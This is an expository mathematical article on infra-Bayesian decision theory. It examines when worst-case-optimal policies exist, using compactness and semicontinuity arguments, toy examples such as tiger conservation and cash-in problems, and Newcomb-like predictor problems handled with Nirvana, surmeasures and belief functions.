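The infra-Bayesian rule is to follow the policy with the highest worst-case value, but such a policy may not exist when there are infinitely many policies. Whether one exists depends heavily on the available actions and the utility function, and hardly at all on the hypothesis.

The hypotheses here are crisp causal laws. *Crisp Supra-Decision Processes*, a post on decision problems in which credal sets govern the transitions, defines such a law by starting from a set E of ordinary environments. Each environment μ in E, together with a policy π, gives a distribution over destinies. The law maps π to the smallest credal set that contains all these distributions. The environments respond to the agent's actions but cannot read its policy. The worst-case value of a policy is

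V(π) = inf { expected utility of π in μ : μ in E }.

For a continuous utility function, the mixtures and limits that the law adds to the distributions from E do not change this number.

### Finitely many policies

With finitely many policies, such as the 128 for two actions, two observations and three steps, one of them has the highest worst-case value. The utility function need not be continuous, and E need not be closed, because the agent can compare the policies' infima as numbers even if no environment attains them.

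Counting proves that a best policy exists, but checking every policy is impractical because their number grows so fast with the number of steps. *Crisp Supra-Decision Processes* gives a faster method for problems in which the agent sees the current state and has a credal set for the next one. Its example is a conservation group that looks after a local population of Sumatran tigers. The probability of extinction within a year is 0.06 if the group manages the population and between 0.08 and 0.2 if it does nothing.

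To see the method at work, add some invented rewards. A year with tigers is worth 1, or 0.9 if the group pays for management, and a year without tigers is worth 0. The group plans for three years without discounting and works backwards:

- In the last year there is no future to protect, so it does nothing and gets 1.
- In the second year, managing is worth 0.9 + 0.94 × 1 = 1.84. Doing nothing is worth 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.80 in the worst case, so it manages.
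- In the first year, managing is worth 0.9 + 0.94 × 1.84 ≈ 2.63 and doing nothing about 2.47, so it manages again.

If the group knew that the extinction probability without management was 0.08, it would never manage. The method works because the probability may take a new value from the credal set each year, so the group can find the worst case one year at a time.

If the agent can randomise, it has infinitely many policies even when there is only one step, so finiteness no longer guarantees that one of them is optimal. Suppose a prize worth 1 is in one of two boxes and the agent has Knightian uncertainty about which. Either deterministic choice has a worst-case value of 0. Choosing the left box with probability x has a worst-case value of min(x, 1 − x), which is highest at x = 1/2. The general reason a best x exists is that the worst-case value is continuous in x and the interval from 0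 to 1 is compact.

Randomising cannot help in a single known environment. *Proof Section to an Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* shows this by treating a randomised policy as a mixture of deterministic ones, so that its expected loss is an average of theirs. This argument does not apply to worst-case values, because different deterministic policies can have different worst environments, as in the two-box example.

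### Gelb's proof for an infinite horizon

Without a last step there are uncountably many deterministic policies. Gelb's 2025 proof that one of them is best replaces counting with compactness and continuity. It has five steps, given here for rewards instead of Gelb's losses:

1. The destinies form a compact space.
2. The policies form a compact space.
3. A crisp causal law is continuous, so a small change in the policy makes a small change in the credal set (Gelb's Proposition 1).
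4. The worst-case value is a continuous function of the policy (Proposition 2).
5. A continuous function on a compact space attains its maximum, so the set of best policies is nonempty. It is also closed (Corollary 1).

In Step 2, two policies are close if they agree on every history up to some late step. Gelb gets compactness from Tychonoff's theorem (a product of compact spaces is compact). For deterministic policies over finite alphabets, the pigeonhole argument for destinies also works, because there are finitely many ways to act in the first T steps.

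For step 3, suppose two policies agree for the first T steps. Then, in any environment, they give the same probability to every history of length T. Gelb measures the distance between distributions with the Kantorovich–Rubinstein metric, which is the largest difference in expected value over all payoff functions whose values at any two destinies differ by no more than the distance between those destinies. Destinies that share their first T steps are at most γ^T apart, so the two distributions are too. This bound holds for every environment in E, so every member of one policy's credal set is within γ^T of a member of the other's. The two sets are therefore at most γ^T apart in Hausdorff distance, which the proof uses to compare sets.

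Step 3 would fail under total variation distance. A destiny records the agent's actions, so two policies that agree for a million steps and then always differ produce distributions at the maximum distance of 1.

Step 4 must show that V(π_k) converges to V(π) whenever policies π_k converge to π. To bound the values from above, Gelb takes the worst distribution m for the limit policy π. By step 3, the credal sets for the π_k contain distributions m_k that converge to m. V(π_k) is at most the expected utility under m_k, which converges to V(π), so V(π_k) cannot exceed V(π) in the limit. To bound the values from below, Gelb takes the worst distribution for each π_k. By compactness, a subsequence of these distributions converges to a member of the credal set for π, and the expected utility under that member is at least V(π).

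Kosoy and Appel proved a more general version of Gelb's Proposition 2 in 2020, as Proposition 5 of their work on belief functions, and Gelb's proof follows the same outline. The 2020 result covers hypotheses made of a-measures and assumes nine conditions on them, one of which is continuity in the policy. Kosoy and Appel impose this condition only on a-measures below a certain size, because the canonical form also contains arbitrarily large ones, and for those even a late change of policy can move the set a long way. Gelb's Proposition 1 shows that crisp causal laws satisfy the continuity condition automatically. The condition rules out some problems in which the environment depends on the policy.

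Both versions let the utility function vary continuously with the policy. Appel included this in case agents that learn their utility function over time turn out to need it.

### Almost any set of environments will do

Gelb's lower bound in step 4 uses the compactness of credal sets, but proving that an optimal policy exists requires only the upper bound. The following argument uses a standard fact about infima and is not part of Gelb's proof.

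Let f_μ(π) be the expected utility of π in the environment μ. *Proof Section to an Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* shows that f_μ is continuous in π by cutting the utility off at a late step, comparing policies up to that step and bounding what remains. Now let policies π_k converge to π. V is the infimum of the f_μ, so V(π_k) ≤ f_μ(π_k) for every μ in E. Letting k grow gives

limsup V(π_k) ≤ f_μ(π),

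where the limsup is the largest value that the V(π_k) keep coming back to or approaching. This holds for every μ in E, so limsup V(π_k) ≤ V(π). A function with this property is called upper semicontinuous. Its value can jump up at a limit but cannot drop.

Let s be the supremum of V, and choose policies π_k whose values converge to s. The policy space is compact, so some subsequence converges to a policy π. Then s ≤ V(π) by upper semicontinuity, and V(π) ≤ s because s is the supremum. So V(π) = s, and π is optimal.

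E only needs to be nonempty. A best policy exists even if E omits its worst environment, although there may then be no environment in E that gives that policy exactly its worst-case value.

With finite alphabets, V is continuous whether or not E is closed, because the bound in step 3 applies to all environments at once. Semicontinuity matters when there are infinitely many possible observations. Suppose a machine shows a whole number that the agent knows nothing about, and the agent then answers yes or no. The agent gets 1 for yes and 0 for no. Let π_k be the policy of answering yes to numbers up to k and no to larger ones. Each π_k has worst-case value 0, because the machine might show k + 1. These policies converge to the policy of always answering yes, which has value 1. V is therefore discontinuous, but it jumps up at the limit, and always answering yes is optimal.

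The general argument also works when observations are whole numbers. There are still only countably many histories, so one can list them and apply the pigeonhole principle to the action at each one in turn. The space of policies is therefore compact, even though the space of destinies is not. Each f_μ is still continuous for discounted utility, because finitely many histories carry nearly all the probability over any fixed number of steps. The argument does not cover observations that range over a continuum, where a limit of policies may be too irregular for expected values to be defined.

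### Utility functions that drop at a limit

The semicontinuity argument assumes that each f_μ is continuous, which depends on the utility function. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example where continuity fails. An agent can cash in once, at a step of its choice. Without discounting, it gets 1 − 1/n if it cashes in at step n and 0 if it never does.

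An optimal policy can fail to exist even with two actions, one known environment and no Knightian uncertainty. Suppose an agent can wait or cash in at each step. Cashing in at step 100 gives utility 0.99, and each later step gives slightly more. The supremum is 1, but no policy attains it. The space of policies is compact, and the policies "cash in at step n" converge to never cashing in as n grows. But utility is discontinuous at that limit. It approaches 1 along the sequence, while never cashing in gives 0 and is the worst policy.

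Wyeth and Hutter extend AIXI, Hutter's model of an ideal agent that weighs computable hypotheses by their simplicity, to goals other than reward. They guarantee an optimal policy by requiring the utility function to be continuous and using the compactness of the space of destinies. Their setting includes worst-case evaluation because some of AIXI's hypotheses stop making predictions at some point, and Wyeth and Hutter suggest treating the missing probability as total ignorance. A policy's value is then its lowest expected utility over a credal set.

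Discounted reward is always continuous. To put the cash-in problem in discounted form, suppose that cashing in at step n pays 1 − 1/n per step from then on. The utility is then γ^n(1 − 1/n), which falls towards 0 as n grows. With γ = 0.99, steps 10 and 11 tie for best, at about 0.81. The best step is roughly 1/√(1 − γ), which is 32 for γ = 0.999 and 100 for γ = 0.9999. Each of these problems has an optimal policy, but as the discounting weakens, the optimal policies converge to never cashing in.

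The discounting does not have to be geometric. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) proves existence for any discount weights with a finite sum, given finite alphabets and rewards between 0 and 1. Weights such as 1/(1 + t), a common form of hyperbolic discounting in economics, do not have a finite sum. With such weights, the environment's rewards must themselves become small at late times, and they must do so for all policies at once. The undiscounted cash-in problem has no optimal policy even though each policy receives no reward after some step, because that step depends on the policy.

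Continuity is stronger than necessary for an optimal policy to exist. An agent that gets 1 if the red light never comes on and 0 otherwise has a discontinuous utility function, but it still has an optimal policy when the alphabets are finite. In a given environment, the probability that the light stays off for the first N steps depends only on how the agent acts in those steps, so it is continuous in the policy. The probability that the light never comes on is the infimum of these probabilities over N, so it is upper semicontinuous in the policy, as is any infimum of continuous functions.

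The opposite goal, making the light come on at some time, may have no best policy. If the agent can press a button only once, and a press at step n turns the light on with probability 1 − 1/n, then no policy is best, as in the cash-in problem. With finite alphabets, a best policy always exists when the goal is to prevent something forever, but may not exist when the goal is to bring something about without a deadline.

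### Infinitely many actions

Suppose an agent faces a bandit problem in which it pulls one of infinitely many levers, called arms, once, and arm n pays 1 − 1/n. No arm is best, because each pays less than the next. Neither discounting nor a finite horizon helps, since there is only one step. The payoff is continuous, but the set of arms, like the set of whole numbers, is not compact.

If we add an arm that pays 1 and treat it as the limit of the others, the action space is compact, the payoff is continuous, and the new arm is optimal. If the new arm paid 0 instead, the space would still be compact, but the payoff would drop at the limit and there would again be no optimal policy.

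An infinite set of actions still contains an optimal one if the set is compact and the payoff is continuous. For example, an agent that randomises by choosing a coin's bias has one action for every bias from 0 to 1. In the two-box problem, with a coin that nothing else can predict or influence, the fair coin is optimal and has a worst-case value of 1/2. If every coin except the fair one were available, no choice would be optimal, because the agent could get a worst-case value as close to 1/2 as it liked but could not reach it.

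The general theory of imprecise probability also puts the compactness condition on the options. Troffaes treats each decision as a gamble and shows that an admissible decision exists if the set of available gambles is nonempty and weakly compact. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If arm n gave a reward of 1/n, the set of arms would still not be compact, but the first arm would be best.

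### Planning for only T steps

With finite alphabets and discounted reward, an agent can get close to the optimum without any topology. Let V_T(π) be the worst-case value of π when the agent counts only rewards from the first T steps. In every environment, the remaining rewards add at least 0 and at most γ^T to the expected utility. This is still true after taking the infimum over environments:

V_T(π) ≤ V(π) ≤ V_T(π) + γ^T.

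Let π_T be a policy that maximises V_T. One exists because there are only finitely many ways to act for T steps. For any other policy π,

V(π) ≤ V_T(π) + γ^T ≤ V_T(π_T) + γ^T ≤ V(π_T) + γ^T.

So a policy that is optimal for the first T steps loses at most γ^T compared with any policy. The derivation uses only arithmetic and places no conditions on E.

The number of steps needed is the smallest T for which γ^T is at most the tolerance:

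| Discount factor | Steps for a tolerance of 0.01 | Steps for a tolerance of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 44 | 66 |
| 0.99 | 459 | 688 |
| 0.999 | 4,603 | 6,905 |

Tightening the tolerance lengthens the horizon relatively little, but making the agent ten times as patient multiplies it by about ten. The bound cannot be improved in general. If all rewards before step T are 0 and the first action determines whether every reward from step T on is 1 or 0, a policy that is optimal for the first T steps may lose exactly γ^T.

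*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) gives a related bound for a single environment and general discount weights. Two policies that agree for the first k steps differ in value by at most the fraction of the total weight that lies beyond step k. This bound also gives a short proof of steps 3 and 4 for discounted reward. If the values of two policies differ by at most γ^T in every environment, their worst-case values also differ by at most γ^T, so V is continuous. The rest of Gelb's proof for finite alphabets is the pigeonhole argument for policies.

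Near-optimal policies are also easier to compute. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) shows that they are computable in environments that are certain never to stop producing observations. It cuts off the future once the remaining discount weight falls below half the tolerance, which leaves the other half for numerical error. For γ = 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.01, this cut-off comes after 528 steps. Finding an exactly optimal action can be harder, because two actions may have equal values, and no finite number of approximations can prove that two real numbers are equal. An infra-Bayesian agent must also approximate the infimum over E, and truncating the horizon does not make this easier.

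### What near-optimality gives up

The lack of an optimal policy has little effect on the value itself. Regret compares a policy's value with the supremum over all policies, so it still makes sense when no policy attains that supremum. Problems arise when the agent reconsiders its plan.

In the undiscounted cash-in problem, an agent with a tolerance of 0.01 might plan to act at step 100. If it plans again at step 100 with the same tolerance, it can postpone acting until step 200, and then postpone again. An agent that keeps doing this never cashes in and gets nothing, even though each of its plans is within 0.01 of the supremum.

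This can happen even when an optimal policy exists. In the version with an income and γ = 0.99, the best choice at any step n from step 11 on is to cash in at once, which is worth 1 − 1/n measured from that step. Waiting one step and then cashing in is worth 0.99(1 − 1/(n + 1)), which is less than 0.01 below the best choice for every n. An agent that accepts any action within 0.01 of the best can therefore wait forever and get 0, while the optimal policy gets 0.81. In a known environment, errors of up to δ at every step can add up to a loss of δ/(1 − γ). For this agent to keep its total loss below 0.01, each choice must be within 0.0001 of the best. Truncation avoids the problem only if the agent carries out its entire original T-step plan.

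Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which an agent never collects a reward because its planning horizon is short. The reward grows each time the agent waits, from 1/2 to 2/3 and so on towards 1. At every step the agent maximises its total reward over the next two steps, so it plans to wait once and then collect. One step later it makes the same plan again. An agent with geometric discounting waits for a finite time and then takes the reward. More generally, Lattimore and Hutter show that among discounting rules that depend only on how far away a reward is, geometric discounting is the only one under which an agent never changes its plan.

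An exactly optimal policy can also be simpler than a near-optimal one. *Crisp Supra-Decision Processes* presents Appel and Kosoy's result that, in problems with finitely many visible states, finitely many actions and geometric discounting, some optimal policy for the infinite horizon depends only on the current state. The proof, in *Proof Section to Crisp Supra-Decision Processes*, starts with any optimal policy, modifies it one step at a time and takes the limit.

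This makes counting possible again. The tiger problem has two states and two actions, which give four policies, but only two need comparing because the choice after extinction makes no difference. With the rewards above and γ = 0.9, always managing has a worst-case value of 0.09/(1 − 0.9 × 0.94) ≈ 0.58, and never managing has 0.1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 0.36. The best infinite-horizon policy is therefore to manage for as long as there are tigers. A group that optimises over a 44-year horizon instead comes within 0.01 of this value, but its plan depends on the year, and it stops protecting the tigers in the last year.

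## Problems in which a predictor reads the agent's policy

Until now, the environment's response has depended only on the history and the agent's latest action. In Newcomb's problem it also depends on the agent's policy. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, credit a 1969 essay by Robert Nozick with introducing the puzzle to philosophy. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. The agent can take either the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor called Omega has put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that the agent would one-box.

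If Omega is always right, one-boxers leave with $1 million and two-boxers with $1,000. Causal decision theory counts only an action's effects, so it recommends two-boxing, because nothing the agent does now can change what is in the boxes. Evidential decision theory judges an action by what one would expect on learning that the agent had taken it, so it recommends one-boxing.

Updateless decision theory compares whole policies from the standpoint of an agent that has not yet observed anything, counting the effects each policy has through others' predictions. In counterfactual mugging, Omega flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Paying is worth (10,000 − 100)/2 = $4,950 in expectation, and refusing is worth nothing. Updateless decision theory therefore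 recommends paying, whereas according to *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism*, causal and evidential decision theory both recommend refusing.

Kosoy and Appel model these problems as policy-selection environments, in which the probabilities of the next observation depend on the policy as well as the history and the latest action. When the environment is known, the updateless choice is the policy with the highest expected utility.

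### Predictors that look arbitrarily far ahead

Suppose the agent plays Newcomb's problem in every round, forever. Kosoy and Appel require every hypothesis to satisfy Hausdorff continuity, the continuity in the policy that Gelb derived for crisp causal laws. Under this condition, a very late change of policy barely affects what happens now. Formally, for every ε there must be a time T such that, if two policies agree up to T, each a-measure in one policy's set is within ε of an a-measure in the other's, again ignoring very large a-measures.

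An Omega that fills the box when it predicts one-boxing in each of the next 100 rounds satisfies the condition, because a change of policy in round one million doesn't affect the box until about round 999,900. Omega may also look at the whole policy, provided that changes in distant rounds have little effect on present probabilities. The condition rules out an Omega that fills the box only for agents that one-box forever, because a single deviation, however late, would leave the box empty in the first round.

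The 2020 work uses Hausdorff continuity to prove that an optimal policy exists and to recover a hypothesis from its finite stages. Two examples, not taken from that work, show what happens to the existence result without continuity. The transparent box holds $1, and the opaque box holds $10 when full. The agent fixes its choices for all rounds in advance. The first predictor fills the opaque box in every round if the agent always one-boxes, and never fills it otherwise. The second fills it in every round if the agent one-boxes at least once, and never fills it otherwise. The table gives average earnings per round in dollars, with the usual discount weight (1 − γ)γ^n on round n, counting from 0.

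| Plan | Box full only if the agent always one-boxes | Box full only if the agent one-boxes at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | 10 | 10 |
| Always two-box | 1 | 1 |
| Two-box only in round n | (1 − γ)γ^n | 10 + (1 − γ)γ^n |
| One-box only in round n | 1 − (1 − γ)γ^n | 11 − (1 − γ)γ^n |

Both predictors violate Hausdorff continuity, but only one leaves the agent without an optimal policy. With the predictor that requires constant one-boxing, always one-boxing earns $10 per round and no other plan earns more than $1. As n grows, the plans that two-box only in round n converge to always one-boxing. Their values tend to 0, while the value at the limit is 10. The semicontinuity argument for optimal policies allows this upward jump.

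With the other predictor, the agent does better the longer it postpones its one round of one-boxing. For γ = 0.9, one-boxing only in round 0 is worth $10.90 per round, only in round 10 about $10.965, and only in round 50 about $10.9995. The supremum is $11, but no plan reaches it. As the one-boxing round moves later, the plans converge to always two-boxing, which earns $1. Discounting removed the same problem when an agent could choose when to cash in, because a late action affected only late rewards. It does not help here because a late action determines whether the box is full in round 0.

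The difficulty does not appear in any single problem with a finite horizon. With ten rounds there are 1,024 plans, so at least one must be optimal. Without discounting, every plan that one-boxes exactly once earns 9 × 11 + 10 = $109, while always two-boxing earns $10. With discounting, the best plan is to one-box only in the last round, and the same is true with a thousand rounds. Hausdorff continuity holds automatically in each of these finite problems, since policies that agree through the last round are identical. But as the horizon grows, the optimal plans converge to always two-boxing, which is far from optimal when there is no last round.

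Planning for only T steps also fails, because it assumes that the agent's first T choices determine its first T rewards. Here, they may not determine even the first reward. Near-optimal plans still exist. For example, one-boxing only in round 50 comes within a tenth of a cent of the supremum, but the agent has to follow the plan. If it would always postpone again when round 50 arrived, it would never one-box, so a perfect predictor would leave its box empty from the start.

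An optimal policy exists again if the predictor's foresight is limited. If Omega fills the box whenever the agent will one-box at least once in the current round or the next 99, the best plan is to one-box only in every hundredth round, which earns an average of $10.99 per round.

### Recovering a hypothesis from its finite stages

A policy stub is a policy that specifies no actions after some finite time. Kosoy and Appel's Theorem 2 shows that a hypothesis's sets for stubs determine its sets for full policies, and vice versa. A stub's set is formed by taking the sets for all full policies that extend it, cutting the histories off where the stub ends, and adding mixtures and limits. In the other direction, a full policy's set contains every a-measure whose cut-off version at each finite time belongs to the corresponding stub's set, because no observation at any finite time could rule such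 an a-measure out.

The predictor that demands constant one-boxing shows why this needs Hausdorff continuity. One extension of the stub "one-box in the first n rounds" is to one-box forever, which gives n full boxes. Every other extension deviates at some point and gives n empty boxes. The stub's set therefore contains both outcomes for every n. As a result, the reconstruction assigns the policy of always one-boxing a distribution in which every box is empty, although the original hypothesis did not allow this.

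The added distribution lowers the worst-case value of always one-boxing from 10 to 0, while always two-boxing is still worth 1. An agent that used the reconstructed hypothesis would therefore two-box forever. In this example, an optimal policy exists without Hausdorff continuity, but the description by finite stages gives the wrong policy.

### Uncertainty about the predictor

An agent may not know which predictor it faces. Theorem 6 of the 2020 work covers a set S of policy-selection environments, each continuous in the policy, and assumes that S has a uniform modulus of continuity. This means that for every ε there is a single time n that works for the whole set. In every environment in S, changing the policy only after time n changes the probabilities of what happens now by at most ε. A finite set always has this property. Under this assumption, S translates into a hypothesis Θ with the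 same optimal policies for every continuous utility function U:

argmax_π inf { E[U] for π in e : e in S } = argmax_π E_Θ(π)[U],

where argmax_π stands for the set of policies with the highest value and E_Θ(π)[U] is the lower expectation of U over Θ(π). Kosoy and Appel call this maximin updateless decision theory. If S contains a single environment, it is ordinary updateless choice.

An optimal policy exists even without the uniform modulus. In each environment, expected utility is still a continuous function of the policy, so the semicontinuity argument applies to every nonempty S.

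The translation does need it, as another invented example shows. Suppose predictor k fills the opaque box in every round if the agent one-boxes in each of the first k rounds, and in no round otherwise. Each predictor looks only finitely far ahead, but the agent does not know how far. If the agent always one-boxes, every predictor fills the box and the agent earns $10 per round. If it ever deviates, some predictor looks far enough ahead to notice, so its worst case is an empty box in every round. Always one-boxing is therefore optimal.

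Suppose one policy always one-boxes, and another one-boxes for n rounds and two-boxes from then on. The set for the second policy contains a distribution with full boxes and another with empty boxes, because some of the predictors look beyond round n and others do not. The set for the first policy contains only full boxes. As n grows, the second policy converges to the first but the sets stay apart, so Hausdorff continuity fails and S does not translate into a hypothesis. In the proof of Theorem 6, Kosoy and Appel check four conditions on the translated sets: they are nonempty, their minimal points are bounded, normalisation works, and they satisfy Hausdorff continuity. The first three hold for any nonempty S, because every environment contributes an ordinary distribution with b = 0, and only the fourth uses the modulus.

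The predictor that is satisfied with a single round of one-boxing cannot arise in this way, because its value function drops at a limit and the worst case over any set of continuous environments is upper semicontinuous. An agent with Knightian uncertainty about how far ahead Omega looks therefore always has an optimal policy.

Kosoy and Appel acknowledge that their analysis of these problems takes the right hypothesis as given. It does not show whether an agent could learn that hypothesis by facing the same problem repeatedly.

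### Nirvana

An ordinary environment takes only a history and an action as input, so it cannot depend directly on the agent's policy. Kosoy and Appel nevertheless express many prediction problems as sets of ordinary environments, with one environment for each policy the predictor might have predicted. The agent has Knightian uncertainty about which environment is real.

On its own, this would lead to two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, because one-boxing would yield an empty box at worst, while two-boxing would yield at least $1,000. Kosoy and Appel therefore add a special observation, Nirvana, which occurs whenever the agent acts against the prediction. Nirvana ends the history and counts as infinite reward.

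| | Omega predicted one-boxing | Omega predicted two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent one-boxes | $1,000,000 | Nirvana |
| Agent two-boxes | Nirvana | $1,000 |

The agent takes the minimum of each row. An environment with any chance of Nirvana has infinite expected value, so it is never the minimum. One-boxing is then worth $1 million and two-boxing $1,000, as if Omega's prediction always matched the agent's choice.

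In the comments under *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation*, a reader asked how the infra-Bayesian method differs from evidential decision theory with zero credence in Omega being wrong. According to the reply, the two agree exactly in Newcomb's problem but differ in some other problems.

In XOR blackmail, the infra-Bayesian agent and evidential decision theory disagree. There is a 1 per cent chance that the agent's house has termites, which would cause $1 million in damage. A blackmailer who knows whether there are termites, and can predict the agent, sends a letter demanding $1,000 in exactly two situations: there are no termites and the agent will pay, or there are termites and the agent will not pay. Evidential decision theory recommends paying once the letter arrives, because paying is then evidence that there are no termites. But an agent with a policy of paying gets the letter 99 per cent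 of the time, and its expected loss is 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $10,990. An agent with a policy of refusing has an expected loss of $10,000. The infra-Bayesian agent compares these two figures and refuses. As before, wrong predictions do not affect the comparison. For example, if the blackmailer wrongly expects a refusal, an agent that pays reaches Nirvana in the 1 per cent of cases in which there are termites and the letter arrives.

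Infinite reward also has a less arbitrary interpretation. Kosoy said in the AXRP interview that an empty set of distributions can represent an impossible event. The minimum over an empty set is infinity, so the worst-case rule itself assigns infinite value to a contradiction. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems* takes a related approach in which probability disappears when the agent contradicts the prediction. The post works with losses, and the missing probability contributes zero loss, so a contradiction counts as the best possible outcome but not an infinitely good one.

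### A perfect predictor and transparent boxes

In a one-round variant, both boxes are transparent. One box always contains $1. Omega puts $100 in the other if and only if it predicts that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. The agent sees the contents before it chooses, so a deterministic policy specifies one action for a full box and one for an empty box, which gives four such policies.

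| If full | If empty | What the agent gets from a perfect predictor | Worst case with Nirvana |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | One-box | $100 | $0 |
| One-box | Two-box | $100 | $1 |
| Two-box | One-box | $0 | $0 |
| Two-box | Two-box | $1 | $1 |

In the second row, the agent would one-box if the box were full and two-box if it were empty, but Omega wrongly predicts that it would two-box in both cases. Omega therefore leaves the box empty, and the agent two-boxes and gets $1. This matches Omega's prediction for an empty box. The prediction is wrong only for a full box, which the agent never sees, so the agent never reaches Nirvana, and this environment is its worst case.

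As a result, the policy in the second row ties with always two-boxing, and the agent has no reason to prefer the policy that would earn $100. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems* finds the same failure with $1,000 and $1 million. An agent with this model learns to expect an empty box under every policy, so it can have low regret whatever it would do with a full one. The problem has four policies and a few outcomes, so the failure does not come from an infinite horizon.

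Giving Omega a small probability ε of doing the opposite of what it intended fixes this. If Omega wrongly predicts that the agent would always two-box, the box is still full with probability ε. In that case the agent one-boxes, contradicts the prediction and reaches Nirvana. The wrong prediction therefore has infinite expected value, so the worst case is now the correct prediction, which is worth 100(1 − ε) + ε. With ε = 0.01, this is $99.01, compared with $2 for always two-boxing.

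Treating the perfect predictor as a limit of these noisy ones does not preserve the agent's worst-case value. Suppose the agent knows only that ε is positive and at most 0.01. Its worst case is still $99.01, but infra-Bayesian hypotheses use closed sets. As ε shrinks, the environments with the wrong prediction converge to one in which the box is certainly empty, and the closure adds that environment. An agent that would one-box with a full box gets infinite value in the wrong-prediction environments at every positive ε but only $1 at the limit, so adding the limit lowers its worst case from $99.01 to $1.

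For continuous payoffs, closing a set leaves its lower expectations unchanged. This can fail with infinite rewards, even when there are finitely many outcomes, because an infinite payoff contributes infinity to the expected value at any positive probability and zero at probability zero. A large finite reward R would restore continuity, but no single R is large enough to solve the problem for every positive error rate ε. With a wrong prediction, the agent's expected value would be εR + (1 − ε). For this to be at least as high as with a correct prediction, R must be at least 99/ε − 98, which is $9,802 for ε = 0.01 and about $99 million for a one-in-a-million error rate.

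The order of operations also matters. If, for each policy, we discard all the distributions that contain Nirvana before taking the closure, only the correct predictions remain for the policy in the second row. As ε shrinks, these converge to $100 with certainty, so the closure adds nothing bad.

### Surmeasures and exploration

Kosoy and Appel's main repair is to keep a record of possibilities whose probability has shrunk to zero. A surmeasure is a measure together with a label, "possible" or "impossible", for every history that ends in Nirvana. Any such history with positive weight must be labelled "possible", but one with zero weight may be too. Kosoy and Appel write the weight of a zero-weight history labelled "possible" as 0⁺ and treat it as an infinitesimal probability, and an infinitesimal chance of infinite reward still counts as infinite.

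The construction also changes the distance between measures so that the labels survive in the limit. If two measures disagree about whether some history ending in Nirvana is possible, their distance is at least γ^t, where t is the length of the shortest such history. The noisy environments with the wrong prediction therefore no longer converge to the environment in which the agent has no chance of contradicting Omega. In their new limit, the box is empty with probability 1, and with probability 0⁺ it is full and Nirvana follows. This limit has infinite value, so the agent's worst case is still the correct prediction. Theorem 1 shows that completing the space under the new distance gives exactly the surmeasures.

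With one round and finitely many outcomes, the repair needs much less mathematics. One can attach to each environment a finite list of the histories ending in Nirvana that it allows, and ignore the environment for any policy that could reach one of them. A general theory of limits needs the distance and the completion theorem, but this problem does not.

The alternative is to make the agent explore. A biased coin occasionally reverses the agent's intended action. Omega predicts the intention, knows how the coin will land, and decides whether to fill the box based on the action it expects to result. Suppose Omega wrongly predicts that the agent intends to two-box in both cases. When the coin reverses the action, Omega expects one-boxing and fills the box. The agent sees a full box and intends to one-box, which contradicts the prediction. If the coin reverses 1 per cent of actions, the policy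 in the second row is worth $99, because in that 1 per cent of cases Omega leaves the box empty and the agent one-boxes by accident.

Kosoy told Filan that both repairs are "a little hacky". The infinitesimals make the mathematics much more complicated. Exploration is easier to defend, since learning algorithms often need some randomness anyway, but Kosoy saw no deep philosophical justification for it.

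If a contradiction is worth only as much as the best ordinary outcome, a small chance of error is not enough to favour one-boxing in a single round. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* calculates this for boxes with $1,000 and $1 million, where the loss ranges from 0 for $1,001,000 to 1 for nothing. In this version, Omega errs only by sometimes filling the box for an agent that would two-box. With an error rate of 1 per cent, an agent that always two-boxes and an agent that one-boxes only when the box is full have the same worst-case loss in one round, about 0.989. Over two rounds, the second agent's average loss falls to about 0.979 because it has two chances to contradict a wrong prediction, while the first agent's stays at 0.989. Over many rounds, the second agent's loss approaches 0.001, which corresponds to $1 million per round. Kosoy and Appel had already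 noticed the same limitation in 2020. They considered giving Nirvana the maximum reward forever, which makes the mathematics cleaner, but found this too weak when the chance to expose a wrong prediction is very small or far in the future.

### Going straight from policies to outcomes

These repairs are needed only if the hypothesis must be a set of ordinary environments. A belief function can instead assign outcomes directly to each policy. In transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor, it assigns a full box and $100 to the two policies that one-box when the box is full. It assigns an empty box and $0 to the policy that two-boxes when the box is full and one-boxes when it is empty, and an empty box and $1 to the policy that always two-boxes. The agent compares the four amounts and picks a policy worth $100, without using an infinite reward or taking a limit.

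What one gives up is the interpretation of the belief as uncertainty about which environment is real. Kosoy and Appel distinguish three kinds of hypothesis according to how much of this interpretation is available:

- A causal hypothesis comes from a set of ordinary environments, each with a weight and a constant as in an a-measure. Every member of a policy's set is the result of running that policy in one of these environments, and the same environment also gives a member of the set for every other policy. Causal hypotheses may contain Nirvana.
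- A pseudocausal hypothesis contains no Nirvana and satisfies a consistency rule. Suppose an a-measure is in the set for policy π, and every history to which it gives weight is one that π′ could also have produced. Then it must be in the set for π′ too.
- An acausal hypothesis contains no Nirvana and does not have to satisfy that rule. It only has to meet the general conditions on hypotheses, such as Hausdorff continuity.

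The belief function for transparent Newcomb is acausal but not pseudocausal. The set for always two-boxing contains the outcome "the box is empty and the agent two-boxes". The policy of one-boxing only when the box is full also two-boxes when the box is empty, but its set does not contain this outcome. Adding the outcome to make the belief function pseudocausal would lower this policy's value from $100 to $1, which is how the version with Nirvana went wrong.

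By Theorem 3.1, adding Nirvana turns any pseudocausal hypothesis into a causal one, and removing it recovers the original. The construction starts from what the hypothesis allows for a shorter policy stub and adds that any action beyond the end of that stub leads immediately to Nirvana. Theorem 3.2 gives the same result for acausal hypotheses, with surmeasures in place of measures. Both theorems concern hypotheses on policy stubs, and Theorem 2 extends the results to full policies. One can therefore work either with belief functions that have no infinite rewards or with a set of environments, which requires infinitesimals in the acausal case.

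Most of the well-known puzzles are pseudocausal, including Newcomb's problem, counterfactual mugging and XOR blackmail. In counterfactual mugging, for example, the agent has a 50 per cent chance of exposing a wrong prediction, because the coin lands heads with that probability.

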